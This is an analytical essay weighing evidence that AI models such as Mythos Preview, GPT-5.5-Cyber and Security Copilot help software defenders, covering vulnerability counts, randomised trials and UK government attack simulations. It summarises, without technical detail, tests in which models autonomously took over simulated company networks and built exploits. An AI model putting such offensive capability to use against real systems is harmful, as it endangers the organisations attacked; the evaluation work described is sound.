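Anthropic's best-known figure is that Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two grades on the usual four-grade scale. With roughly 50 partners, that averages about 200 each, which fits Anthropic's statement that most partners found hundreds. Anthropic is slightly inconsistent about who found them, first crediting "we and our approximately 50 partners" and then the partners alone. The difference could be large, because Anthropic's own scan of open-source software had produced another 6,202 candidates in the same two grades. The June update credits the partners alone, which is probably right.

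The 10,000 is a count of flaws discovered. Anthropic gives no totals for how many the partners confirmed or patched, or how many were duplicates among partners using the same software. It attributes this to the industry's custom of waiting 90 days before disclosing a flaw, so that attackers can't use the details before a patch arrives. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a flaw, but not to withhold totals, since knowing that partners had patched, say, 3,000 of the 10,000 would not help an attacker.

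A few partners' results are more informative. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This result counts repairs and includes a comparison, but the comparison is with another Anthropic model on a different version of the browser, and Mozilla may have spent more hours on the later search. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its staff considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, though Anthropic doesn't give the rate. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, a benefit that a count of software flaws would not include.

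Anthropic published much more about its scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. These were the numbers on 22 May:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, from those 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
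| High or critical flaws disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched, from those 530 | 75 |

The 75 patches are 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed, and about 1.2% of those the model had rated as serious. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports in *Project Glasswing: AI Discovery Outpaces Open Source Patching Capacity* (2026) that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 disclosed flaws of all severities, or 6%. Anthropic published the whole sequence and drew attention to the steep drop at each stage, whereas a company that wanted only to impress customers would have published only the figure of 23,019.

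Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Much of the 90-day period still lay ahead, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. All three are plausible, and the first two imply that the number would rise. Anthropic also said that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws already patched, it leaves out the 455 still open. Some of those will take months to patch, so the final average would be longer.

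Anthropic also projected that nearly 3,900 of the scan's 6,202 findings (62.4%) would prove to be serious flaws. The projection holds only if the 4,450 unchecked findings resemble the 1,752 already checked. In April, according to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic was sending its reviewers the most severe findings first. If it kept doing so, the unchecked findings probably include a smaller share of serious flaws than the checked ones.

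Even the 75 patched flaws remain a risk to users who haven't installed the patches. One of the flaws that maintainers patched was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, and would have let an attacker forge a bank website's certificate. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many of those devices have received the patch.

### What 89% agreement on severity shows

In April, Carlini and colleagues offered evidence that Mythos Preview grades the severity of its own findings accurately. Expert contractors reviewed 198 of its vulnerability reports and gave the same grade as the model in 89% of them. In 98%, the two grades were no more than one step apart.

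The first thing to ask of a percentage from 198 cases is how far chance could have moved it. Eighty-nine per cent of 198 is about 176 reports. A standard formula for the 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, 176/198 or 0.889, n is the number of reports, 198, and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The formula gives a midpoint of 0.881 and a margin of 0.044, so the interval runs from about 84% to about 93%. If the 198 reports were a random sample of all the model's reports, the true rate of agreement would plausibly lie in that range.

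The contractors reviewed a filtered set of reports, not a random sample. The model first rated every file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then searched the files, starting with the highest rated, and ran the program to test for suspected bugs. Another copy assessed whether each report was "real and interesting". Anthropic's staff sorted the remaining reports and sent the most severe findings to the contractors. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many reports this process removed. The interval accounts for chance in drawing a sample, but not for the effects of this filtering.

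High agreement is also easy to reach when most cases have the same answer. If the experts graded 85% of the reports in such a sample as critical, a tool that graded every report critical would agree with them 85% of the time without assessing any of the reports. To rule this out, a reader would need to know how many reports the experts put in each grade. The reader would also need to know whether the experts chose their grades before seeing the model's.

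Anthropic's own figures from May suggest that the 89% was too high. Reviewers confirmed that 1,587 findings the model had rated high or critical were real, but agreed that only 1,094 of them (69%) were high or critical. This was an easier test, because a flaw that the model called critical and the reviewer called high still counted as a success. The later sample was also almost nine times as large. The reviewers may have become stricter, or the April reports may have been unusually clear cases. Either way, the 69% is the better guide to how often a serious rating from the model is correct. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes an outside check of 27 findings, 14 of which had the wrong severity, 13 of them too high.

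Overrating the severity of flaws, even real ones, delays more urgent work for someone with a long queue of reports.

### Why a good tool can produce mostly false reports

A security team can infer little from agreement on severity about how many false positives it would find in a tool's raw output. That number depends heavily on how rare real flaws are, and people's intuitive estimates of it tend to be wrong.

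In a hypothetical program of 10,000 files, 50 contain a flaw. A tool that scans every file catches 90% of the flawed ones and flags only 5% of the clean ones, which sounds good.

- The tool flags 90% of the 50 flawed files, which makes 45 true reports.
- It flags 5% of the 9,950 clean files, which makes about 498 false reports.
- The team receives about 543 reports, and 45 ÷ 543 is about 8%.

About 11 in 12 reports are wrong. If each report takes an hour to check, the team spends about 12 hours for every real flaw it finds. The seller could still truthfully advertise that the tool catches 90% of flaws.

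A second check, like the extra copy of the model that Anthropic uses, might keep 90% of the true reports and throw out 99% of the false ones. About 40 true reports and 5 false ones would then remain, raising the share of reports that describe real flaws from 8% to 89%. That is close to the 90.6% that Anthropic reported in May. But the combined system would miss about 10 of the 50 flaws, compared with 5 for the first scan alone. A customer who ran only the first scan would still get reports of which just 8% described real flaws.

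The 8% figure does not establish how much of Mythos Preview's raw output is real, and for memory bugs the share is probably far higher. When a program touches memory that it shouldn't, a tool called Address Sanitizer can detect the error automatically, so the model can prove that the bug exists before reporting it. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory bugs partly for this reason. They say that all 112 memory bugs that the older Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were real, and that they had yet to find a false positive in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. These results may not apply to flaws in a program's logic, such as a rule that lets the wrong user see a file, because there is no equally simple test for them.

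The figures for open-source software also leave the less serious findings mostly unexamined. The 90.6% applies to flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and another 16,817 had lower ratings. Anthropic also sent 1,129 findings, without a prior human check, to maintainers who had asked to receive them directly. If Anthropic published how many of those were real, readers would know much better what an ordinary user of the tool can expect.

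The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the relevant cost is that of the whole search. That was just under $20,000 for about a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings. The total still looks cheap next to an expert's time, but it excludes what people spent on checking and repairing the findings, and there is no matching figure for what a fuzzer or a human team would have found for the same money.

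### OpenAI's half a million fixes

OpenAI's largest number counts repairs, a later stage than Anthropic's. In the three to four months after the March launch of Codex Security, OpenAI's code-scanning product, the tool scanned more than 30 million code changes in over 30,000 codebases. OpenAI reported that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed and that over 500,000 "have automatically been determined to be fixed". A graphic on the same page shows only the larger number, as "500K+ Fixed findings", without the word "automatically".

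OpenAI doesn't explain how the automatic decision works. The tool may rescan the code and confirm that an attack that used to succeed now fails, which would be strong evidence of a fix, or it may only check that the warning has gone away. A warning can disappear because a developer deleted the code for an unrelated reason, or because the model missed on the second pass what it had noticed on the first. If the original finding was a false positive, there was nothing to fix. It is also unclear whether the 70,000 are part of the 500,000. If they are, people have confirmed about 14% of the 500,000, but if they are separate, people may have confirmed none of them.

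The published figures omit how many findings the tool reported, how many were real, and how severe they were. Fixing 500,000 of 600,000 findings would be a remarkable record, but fixing 500,000 of 20 million would suggest that customers ignore most of what the tool reports. The fixes average about 17 for each of the 30,000 codebases, and these could be serious vulnerabilities or minor weaknesses.

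Developers' counts of fixed vulnerabilities are hard to compare. Anthropic said in May that customers of Claude Security had used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 700 a week. OpenAI's total works out to more than 30,000 a week. OpenAI's product may have had many more users, but the gap is so wide that OpenAI probably also uses a looser definition of a fix.

OpenAI's test scores for GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model it was releasing to vetted defenders that day, don't fill the gap:

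| Test | What the model must do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known vulnerabilities | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find vulnerabilities and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% |

By far the biggest improvement is in building exploits, and none of the tests requires writing a patch. The scores are relevant because defenders need to reproduce flaws and sometimes exploit them, but they are weak support for an announcement whose main theme is that finding flaws has become easy and patching them is now the hard part. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that what matters in practice is whether a model finds real flaws and helps defenders "land fixes safely".

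OpenAI's best and most modest evidence on that point comes from Patch the Planet, a scheme it founded with the security firm Trail of Bits. Paid researchers check the models' findings and patches before any maintainer sees them. More than 30 open-source projects had signed up, including Python and cURL, a tool for transferring data. A first five-day sprint raised hundreds of issues for review and got dozens of patches merged. A merged patch means that someone who knows the code, and has no duty to please OpenAI, looked at the change and accepted it. Dozens of merged patches are therefore stronger evidence than 500,000 automatic decisions, though the researchers deserve part of the credit.

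### Who checked, and what they checked

Outsiders have tested these models a good deal, but mostly for how well they attack. In support of its May results, Anthropic cited the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Anthropic also cited the model's lead on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of exploit-building whose development it had supported. OpenAI wrote that a US government centre had worked with it on testing GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before release, but didn't give the results. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a more recent test by the UK institute, in which GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, completed the institute's hardest simulated attack in all 12 attempts. These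 results make it hard to argue that the companies invented their models' abilities, but they don't show whether the models help defenders more than attackers.

The system cards have a similar emphasis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, but they concern whether the model behaves as intended and whether people can monitor its reasoning. None of the seven points about the launch in the short safety overview that OpenAI published with it gives a figure for what defenders gain. The cybersecurity chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, focuses on the tests that inform the Critical rating, which measures potential harm.

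*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, from the security blog flyingpenguin, objects more sharply that Anthropic's 244-page card for Mythos Preview has no count of zero-days in its cybersecurity section and no false-positive rate, and that the claim of "thousands" of vulnerabilities appears only in the announcement and the technical post. The blog's tone is hostile, and Anthropic did not hide the number, since it appears in the company's two most widely read documents. But Anthropic uses the card to set out its process for deciding on a release. If the benefit to defenders helped to justify giving partners the model, the card should include the evidence for that benefit alongside the evidence of risk.

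Carlini and colleagues accept that some of their claims are difficult to verify, so they published hashes of the unpatched flaws. They also acknowledge that a hash proves only that a file existed on a certain date, and that readers cannot tell whether the file is empty until someone reveals it. For the open-source findings, the checks by six outside firms in May are a stronger safeguard. Anthropic calls the firms independent, but it chose which findings they saw and published the results itself.

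The same system card for Mythos Preview describes a more direct kind of test, which Anthropic used to judge biological risk. These tests, called uplift trials, measure how much better people do at a task when they have the model's help. The same design would work for defence. Two groups of security staff could work on the same code for the same number of hours, one with Mythos Preview and one with the tools it already had, and researchers could count the real flaws each group found and fixed.

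## What controlled trials and outside tests have found

Microsoft has run randomised trials of its AI security assistant, Security Copilot, that come close to testing whether such a product benefits defenders. Participants were randomly assigned to do the same work with or without the tool, and Microsoft compared their speed and accuracy. Because assignment was random, a large difference between the groups probably came from the tool and not from the people. But the participants investigated alerts and managed accounts rather than looking for flaws in software, which is the work that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly advertise.

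Microsoft sells the assistant and also ran the trials, through its Office of the Chief Economist. In *Selected Copilot Experiments*, a presentation from that office, Edelman (2024) stresses that the participants were outsiders. Using outsiders is a useful safeguard, but Microsoft still chose the tasks, the scoring and what to publish.

### The first Security Copilot trials

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of 149 novices in October 2023 and 147 security professionals that winter. Participants examined two staged attacks on a company, one involving ransomware and the other a hijacked email account. They answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a summary of what had happened.

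| Measure | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 15, without and with Copilot | 7.15 and 9.67 (35% higher) | 9.07 and 9.74 (7% higher) |
| Time saved at equal accuracy | 26% | 23% |
| Key facts in the summary, out of 15, without and with Copilot | 5.9 and 10.6 | 4.7 and 7.0 |

The professionals' results matter more to a company that already employs analysts. With Copilot, the professionals scored two-thirds of a point higher out of 15 for accuracy and saved a worthwhile amount of time. They were 26% slower on one task, choosing how to respond to the attack, perhaps because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. Edelman and colleagues concede that the tasks closely matched what Copilot could do and that the professionals had to work without their usual tools. Both conditions probably made Copilot look better than it would in an ordinary office.

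The count of key facts is a weaker measure than it seems. Participants could paste in the summary that Copilot had written, and Microsoft used a language model to check how many of the 15 facts it included, but not to look for false or unsupported statements. A summary with ten of the facts and three false statements would therefore have scored ten. The count may also partly reward length. Without Copilot, novices included more of the facts than professionals did, perhaps because professionals write shorter summaries.

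Novices who used Copilot estimated that it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only about 5 minutes longer. Edelman and colleagues suggest that users may have been imagining how long equally good work would have taken them alone, which is reasonable, since many people in the control group gave up on hard questions. Even so, a gap that large is a reason to be careful with any study that relies on people's own estimates of time saved.

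A second set of trials tested Copilot on routine IT work such as finding out why an employee couldn't sign in. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, analysed the work of 181 freelancers and found that those with Copilot were 34.5% more accurate and 29.8% faster. The control group could use any other tool, and a quarter of its members reported using a different AI, mostly ChatGPT. This made the trials a harder test of Copilot than a comparison with people who had no AI, and closer to the choice a customer faces.

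*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on such tools, classifies the first Copilot trials as an unblinded vendor self-evaluation that nobody has independently replicated. The trials were unblinded in that participants knew whether they had the tool, which is hard to avoid with an assistant that people talk to. The lack of replication is the more serious weakness, and an outside team could remedy it.

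### A phishing agent that is sometimes wrong

Microsoft's more recent trials tested agents, which do part of the job themselves. One agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing (messages meant to trick people into giving away passwords or money). It closes the reports it classifies as harmless and passes the rest to an analyst. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, reports that analysts with the agent caught up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work as analysts without it.

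In the trial, 167 outside analysts each judged 25 emails. A control group saw them in random order with no help. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious first. A third group got the same order but didn't know that an agent had chosen it. Bono compared the last two groups to separate the value of the sorting from the value of the explanations. Sorting the emails and removing those the agent had cleared accounted for 83% of the headline gain.

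The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created artificial mistakes by swapping some of its verdicts and writing plausible reasons for them. He could then calculate the gain for an agent that was always right and for one that was right less often:

| Share of reported emails that are malicious | Agent makes no errors | Agent catches 80% of malicious emails, and 80% of its alarms are correct |
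|---|---|---|
| About 12%, as in the sample | 6.5 times | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 4.0 times | 3.1 times |

Bono reports all four figures, but the abstract gives only the gain of 6.5 times, which assumes an agent that makes no errors. Bono says the 80% figures closely match Microsoft's own measurements on large samples, so a customer whose email resembles Microsoft's should expect a gain of about 5 times, which is still very large.

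Defenders want accuracy as well as speed, because an email that the agent wrongly clears may reach its target. Suppose that employees report 1,000 emails and 120 are malicious. Working alone, the analysts in the trial caught 79% of malicious emails, which would be about 95 of the 120. An agent with 80% accuracy passes 96 malicious emails and 24 harmless ones to the analysts, who correctly confirm 88% of the malicious ones, or about 84. The analysts read 120 emails instead of 1,000, but they catch about 11 fewer attacks.

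After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates the loss at 4 percentage points, or about 5 emails in this example, and finds that it is not statistically significant. He concludes that productivity rises without any loss of protection, but the data don't support so strong a conclusion. The published p-value of 0.497 implies a 95% interval from roughly a 15-point loss to an 8-point gain. That interval is too wide to show whether the catch rate stayed within 3 points of the manual rate, which is what Bono had set out to learn.

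Having analysts review the emails the agent had cleared did not help much either. When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. Bono infers that there is little point in people reviewing cleared emails, and the product already closes those reports automatically. The same result could also support having analysts check a sample of cleared emails without seeing the verdict. These checks would take time, and they would also show a customer how many attacks the agent lets through.

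### Trial results in live use and in a sales brochure

The other agent trial concerned the rules that decide who may sign in to a company's systems, and from which devices. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, gave 162 freelance administrators four tasks in a simulated company. Those with the agent were 48% more accurate than those without it. The largest improvement was in spotting which standard protections the company lacked. Administrators with the agent still made many mistakes on that task, but they averaged 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 for those without it.

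The trial's other headline result is a 43% time saving. The control group took 61.9 minutes on average and the agent's users took 40.4, which is 35% less. Microsoft reached 43% by estimating how much longer the control group would have needed to match the other group's accuracy, based on control group members who took longer and scored higher. The adjustment is sensible because people who give up early look fast, but it assumes that extra time would have improved everyone's answers as much as that comparison suggests. Careful people may take longer and also score higher for other reasons. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether administrators came to rely too much on the agent. The phishing trial suggests that such overreliance is a real danger.

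Microsoft has also studied customers who use Copilot in real security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for signs of attack. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 adopters with 88 similar non-adopters and found that adopters were closing incidents about 30% faster in the third month. A follow-up with 378 adopters, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), found 22.88% fewer alerts per incident and a 68% lower chance that a team would have to reopen an incident.

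These customers were not randomly assigned to adopt Copilot. A company might buy the assistant in the same quarter that it hires three analysts and replaces its old monitoring software, and all three changes could shorten the time to close an incident. Matching customers by size or past performance reduces this problem but can't remove it, a caveat both papers include. The two results from 2025 also lose statistical significance in some of the follow-up's alternative checks.

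A Microsoft sales brochure uses the figures without these cautions. It presents the 22.88% as proof of "a dramatic improvement in signal clarity", although the study found only a fragile association. For the 49% increase in key facts among professionals, it describes summaries as "ensuring critical details were not missed", but professionals with Copilot included an average of only 7 of the 15 key facts in the trial. The researchers were fairly open about the limits of their work and the brochure exaggerated their findings, so the papers are a better guide to what the trials found.

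### Trials by people who don't sell the tool

University researchers have also tested AI assistance, with less encouraging results so far. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues at four German universities recruited freelance developers to build a small website with user accounts. One group used no AI, another the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third the paid version. Two reviewers then checked each site for five common kinds of security weakness.

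Among the 159 participants whose work counted, the reviewers found no significant difference in security between the three groups. Experienced programmers wrote safer code whether or not they had Gemini. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but it may have missed a small one. The researchers also dropped 30 of the original 189 participants for using the wrong tools, which slightly weakens the benefit of assigning people to groups. The task was to write new code, whereas the AI developers' boldest claims are about finding flaws in existing code.

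An Italian and Dutch team has planned a trial much closer to those claims. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes how 60 freelance developers will each repair two vulnerable programs with AI help and two without. The developers can run visible tests as often as they like. After they submit a patch, the researchers run hidden tests that try other ways of exploiting the same flaw. The team uses the term "fake fix" for a patch that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, leaving a program that seems to work but is still vulnerable.

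OpenAI's count of 500,000 findings that it has automatically determined to be fixed would mean much more if each fix had passed hidden tests of this kind. Biolo and colleagues expect AI to make repairs faster but less secure, though so far they have reported only a pilot with eight doctoral students. Repairs with AI were a little faster, averaging 13.8 minutes against 15.6, but no less secure. With AI, 8 of 16 submissions passed all the security tests, compared with 7 of 16 without it, and a difference of one submission is not evidence for either side. Both of the fake fixes came from people working without AI.

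Researchers at the University of South Florida joined a university's security operations centre as analysts and spent 14 months there building an assistant that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*). Other analysts could use it during the last four months. They reused its output in their final report in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time.

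The researchers had no product to sell, but they were evaluating a tool they had made. They compared the time analysts took with the assistant against the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. Microsoft's novices overestimated their savings about sevenfold, so the true saving here could be well below 30%. The 90% figure is more reliable because it comes from records of what analysts did, but it doesn't measure whether the answers they copied were right. Banstola and colleagues think the reuse rate was high mainly because the assistant presented its evidence in the form analysts already used, which let them check it quickly. If they are right, two tools built on the same model could differ greatly in how much they help defenders.

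Analysts at the security firm eSentire also seem to want evidence more than verdicts. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied 45 of them, who asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions over ten months, according to SecurityBrief UK. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* reports that only 4% of their requests were for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. This is useful to anyone designing such a tool, but it doesn't show whether the analysts stopped more attacks.

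None of these trials used Mythos Preview, Astra or a later model of the same class. Biolo and colleagues piloted their trial with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old, and the strongest options for the full trial are GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mythos is far better at hacking than the models tested, so neither a disappointing result with them nor Microsoft's good results with Copilot can show whether a claim about Mythos is true.

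### Aisle's re-test of Anthropic's examples

Within days of Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos Preview, the security company Aisle tested small models that anyone can download on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort, Aisle's chief scientist, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that these models "recovered much of the same analysis". Fort argues that the advantage in this field lies more in the system around a model, and the security expertise built into that system, than in the model itself.

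Aisle sells a system of that kind and competes with Anthropic. Its marketing page, *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, uses the re-test to promote its product. According to the page, all eight models tested, including one that was tiny by current standards, detected a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had featured. Another small model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Aisle's test needs the same scrutiny as Anthropic's claims, because Aisle gains if customers believe that Mythos is nothing special, just as Anthropic gains if they believe the opposite.

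The main objection is that Aisle had already done the hardest part. A commenter in evelinag's (2026) Hacker News thread on *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* quotes Aisle's statement that it gave the models the vulnerable function (a short section of a program) directly, "often with contextual hints". Mythos Preview had to find that function among the vast number in an operating system. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, an essay on the arguments of sceptics, points out that Aisle did not show that a cheap model could find the same flaws if simply pointed at a large program. Aisle's models also described the flaws without building working exploits, a step that Aisle acknowledges may require a model like Mythos.

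Another commenter in the thread defends the test, arguing that a good system breaks a program into pieces and supplies hints automatically, so each model in it faces a task much like the one Aisle set. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic's own process also narrowed the search first. But Mythos Preview did that narrowing itself, while in the re-test people who already knew where the flaw was chose the function. To settle the matter, Aisle would have to run a small model through the whole search, starting from the complete program, and record what it found and how much the search cost.

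The re-test also left doubts about false positives. The website halfbuilt, which is weak evidence because it is anonymous, says that several of the models reported patched code as vulnerable. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counts 18 correct detections out of 18 and 12 false alarms out of 18.

If those counts are right, the perfect detection rate means very little. The models flagged flawed code every time, but they also flagged sound code two-thirds of the time, so a flag is only 1.5 times as likely on flawed code as on sound code. In a program of 10,000 files with 50 flawed ones, models with these rates would flag all 50 along with about 6,630 sound files. Fewer than 1 report in 130 would describe a real flaw. Eighteen cases are too few for a precise rate, and patched code probably looks more suspicious than ordinary code,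 so the models might do better on a whole program, but they would have to do far better before a maintainer would want their reports.

Fort replied to some of this criticism in a comment on *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* He calls the tests with small models "toy experiments" and distinguishes them from the new flaws that Aisle's full system has found in well-protected programs such as curl, FreeBSD and OpenSSL. He says Aisle matches Mythos on that record and sometimes surpasses it. This is better evidence than the re-test because the programs' maintainers can confirm the individual flaws. But it is evidence about Aisle's product, and it doesn't establish that a small model is enough.

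The experiment still weakens one part of Anthropic's case. Cheap models that both defenders and attackers can download can apparently recognise some serious flaws once something has narrowed the search. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* mentions a second study with a similar result. Mythos Preview may therefore add less to what defenders already have than Anthropic's comparisons with its own earlier models suggest.

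### What the government testers measured

The UK's AI Security Institute, which sells nothing, tested Mythos Preview itself. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, the institute had early access to the model and had been running the same kinds of test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview fairly with older models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving fast.

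The institute used two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to solve separate hacking puzzles. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of those at expert level. In the second, a model has to take over a simulated company network by completing 32 steps in sequence. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

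A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). On the first simulation, the rise from the earlier version's 3 completions to 6 could easily be luck with so few attempts. The 95% intervals run from about 11% to 60% for the earlier version and from about 31% to 83% for the newer one. The success on the second simulation is better evidence of progress. By November, when GPT-6.2 Astra completed the institute's hardest simulation in all 12 attempts, chance was no longer a reasonable explanation for the trend.

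In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Those rates amount to growth of about 2.8 times and almost 6 times a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the faster trend.

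These results confirm that Mythos Preview is a very capable attacker, but the simulated networks in the April test had no active defenders or security monitoring. The Decoder notes that this leaves open how the model would fare against a well-defended company. Without defenders, the test also couldn't measure how much the model helps them.

### Why attack scores don't measure defenders' gains

Microsoft's trials and the government tests measure different things, and even together they don't show whether releasing a model leaves defenders better off. Take again the hospital that would lose $1 million a year to hackers without AI, $3 million once attackers had it, and $1.5 million once both sides did. Assume also that the model would halve its losses if only defenders had it:

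| | The hospital lacks the model | The hospital has the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers lack the model | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Attackers have the model | $3 million | $1.5 million |

A trial like Microsoft's holds the attack constant and compares the table's two columns, so it would find that the model halves the hospital's losses. A test like the UK institute's concerns the lower left of the table, where attackers have the model and defenders don't, and it would find that the model makes attackers much more dangerous. Both findings would be correct, but if a release gives the model to everyone, the hospital's losses still rise from $1 million to $1.5 million.

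A restricted-access programme such as Glasswing is meant to keep the hospital in the upper right, where only defenders have the model. How well that works depends on how long attackers go without an equivalent model, which neither a trial nor a simulated attack can measure. Anthropic expects attackers to get one despite the restriction. If it is right, the choice is between the two figures in the lower row, where attackers have such a model, and the trial's result is the relevant one.

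Researchers could get closer to an answer by testing attack and defense in one experiment. They could have a model attack a simulated network defended by teams of people, give half the teams a model of their own, and repeat the exercise with attackers who have only older tools. That would cover all four combinations of attackers and defenders with and without a model, for at least one kind of attack. It would be expensive, because each attempt needs a team of skilled defenders for hours or days, whereas the institute can rerun an unattended simulation ten times at little cost. The expense probably explains part of the imbalance in the evidence. Regulators also need to know about harm more urgently, and a puzzle with a hidden answer is easy to score.

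Some outside tests cover defensive work. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tests 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on analysing security incidents and sorting alerts. Its results are more relevant to defenders than a score for building exploits. But the models work without human analysts in this test, and Microsoft's phishing trial found that a tool's accuracy can differ a good deal from that of the people using it.

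### Who could test the models

Most researchers couldn't have run these experiments on Mythos Preview in the spring, because only Glasswing's members and a few others, such as the UK institute, had access to it. Aisle's re-test used only what Anthropic had published, which is partly why it had to start from known flaws. A university team would have needed Anthropic's permission to use Microsoft's design with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had good reasons to be careful about giving it.

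The later public release only partly solved this problem. Because Fable's filters pass many security requests to an older model, an outsider who tests Fable on defensive work may be measuring the older model, or the filter, without knowing it. The UK institute avoided this difficulty when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra because it could test the model with its safeguards off, which few outsiders can do.

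Glasswing's members had access to the model but had to accept confidentiality terms, which Anthropic loosened in May 2026. Such terms are ordinary, since a careless remark about an unpatched flaw could help an attacker. But to the extent that they also covered members' experience with the model, they limited what outsiders could learn from members' silence. If 50 organisations are free to talk and none complains, the tool probably works fairly well, but the lack of complaints before May is much weaker evidence if members needed permission to speak. Other members may also have had less to say than those whose praise Anthropic published in April, or less freedom to say it. The looser terms allow more members to report disappointing results but don't oblige anyone to, and a member that hopes for early access to the next model has a reason to keep quiet.

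## What maintainers and security teams report from using the tools

Some maintainers and security staff have used the strongest models on their own software and published the results. A maintainer can say with authority whether a reported flaw was real, how serious it was and whether anyone fixed it, which a simulated attack can't establish. But these accounts have no comparison group, because nobody ran the same project over the same months without the model. These users are also unusual, since most maintain famous, heavily tested programs, and many got the model or the scan for free from the model's developer.

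### Two scans of curl

The most detailed accounts come from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, which has an estimated 30 billion installations. Anthropic offered open-source projects access to its Mythos model through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed the contract but never received access, and someone who had the model eventually scanned curl for him. According to his post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), the report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes. The report also listed about 20 bugs that the model had not classed as vulnerabilities, and nearly all were real.

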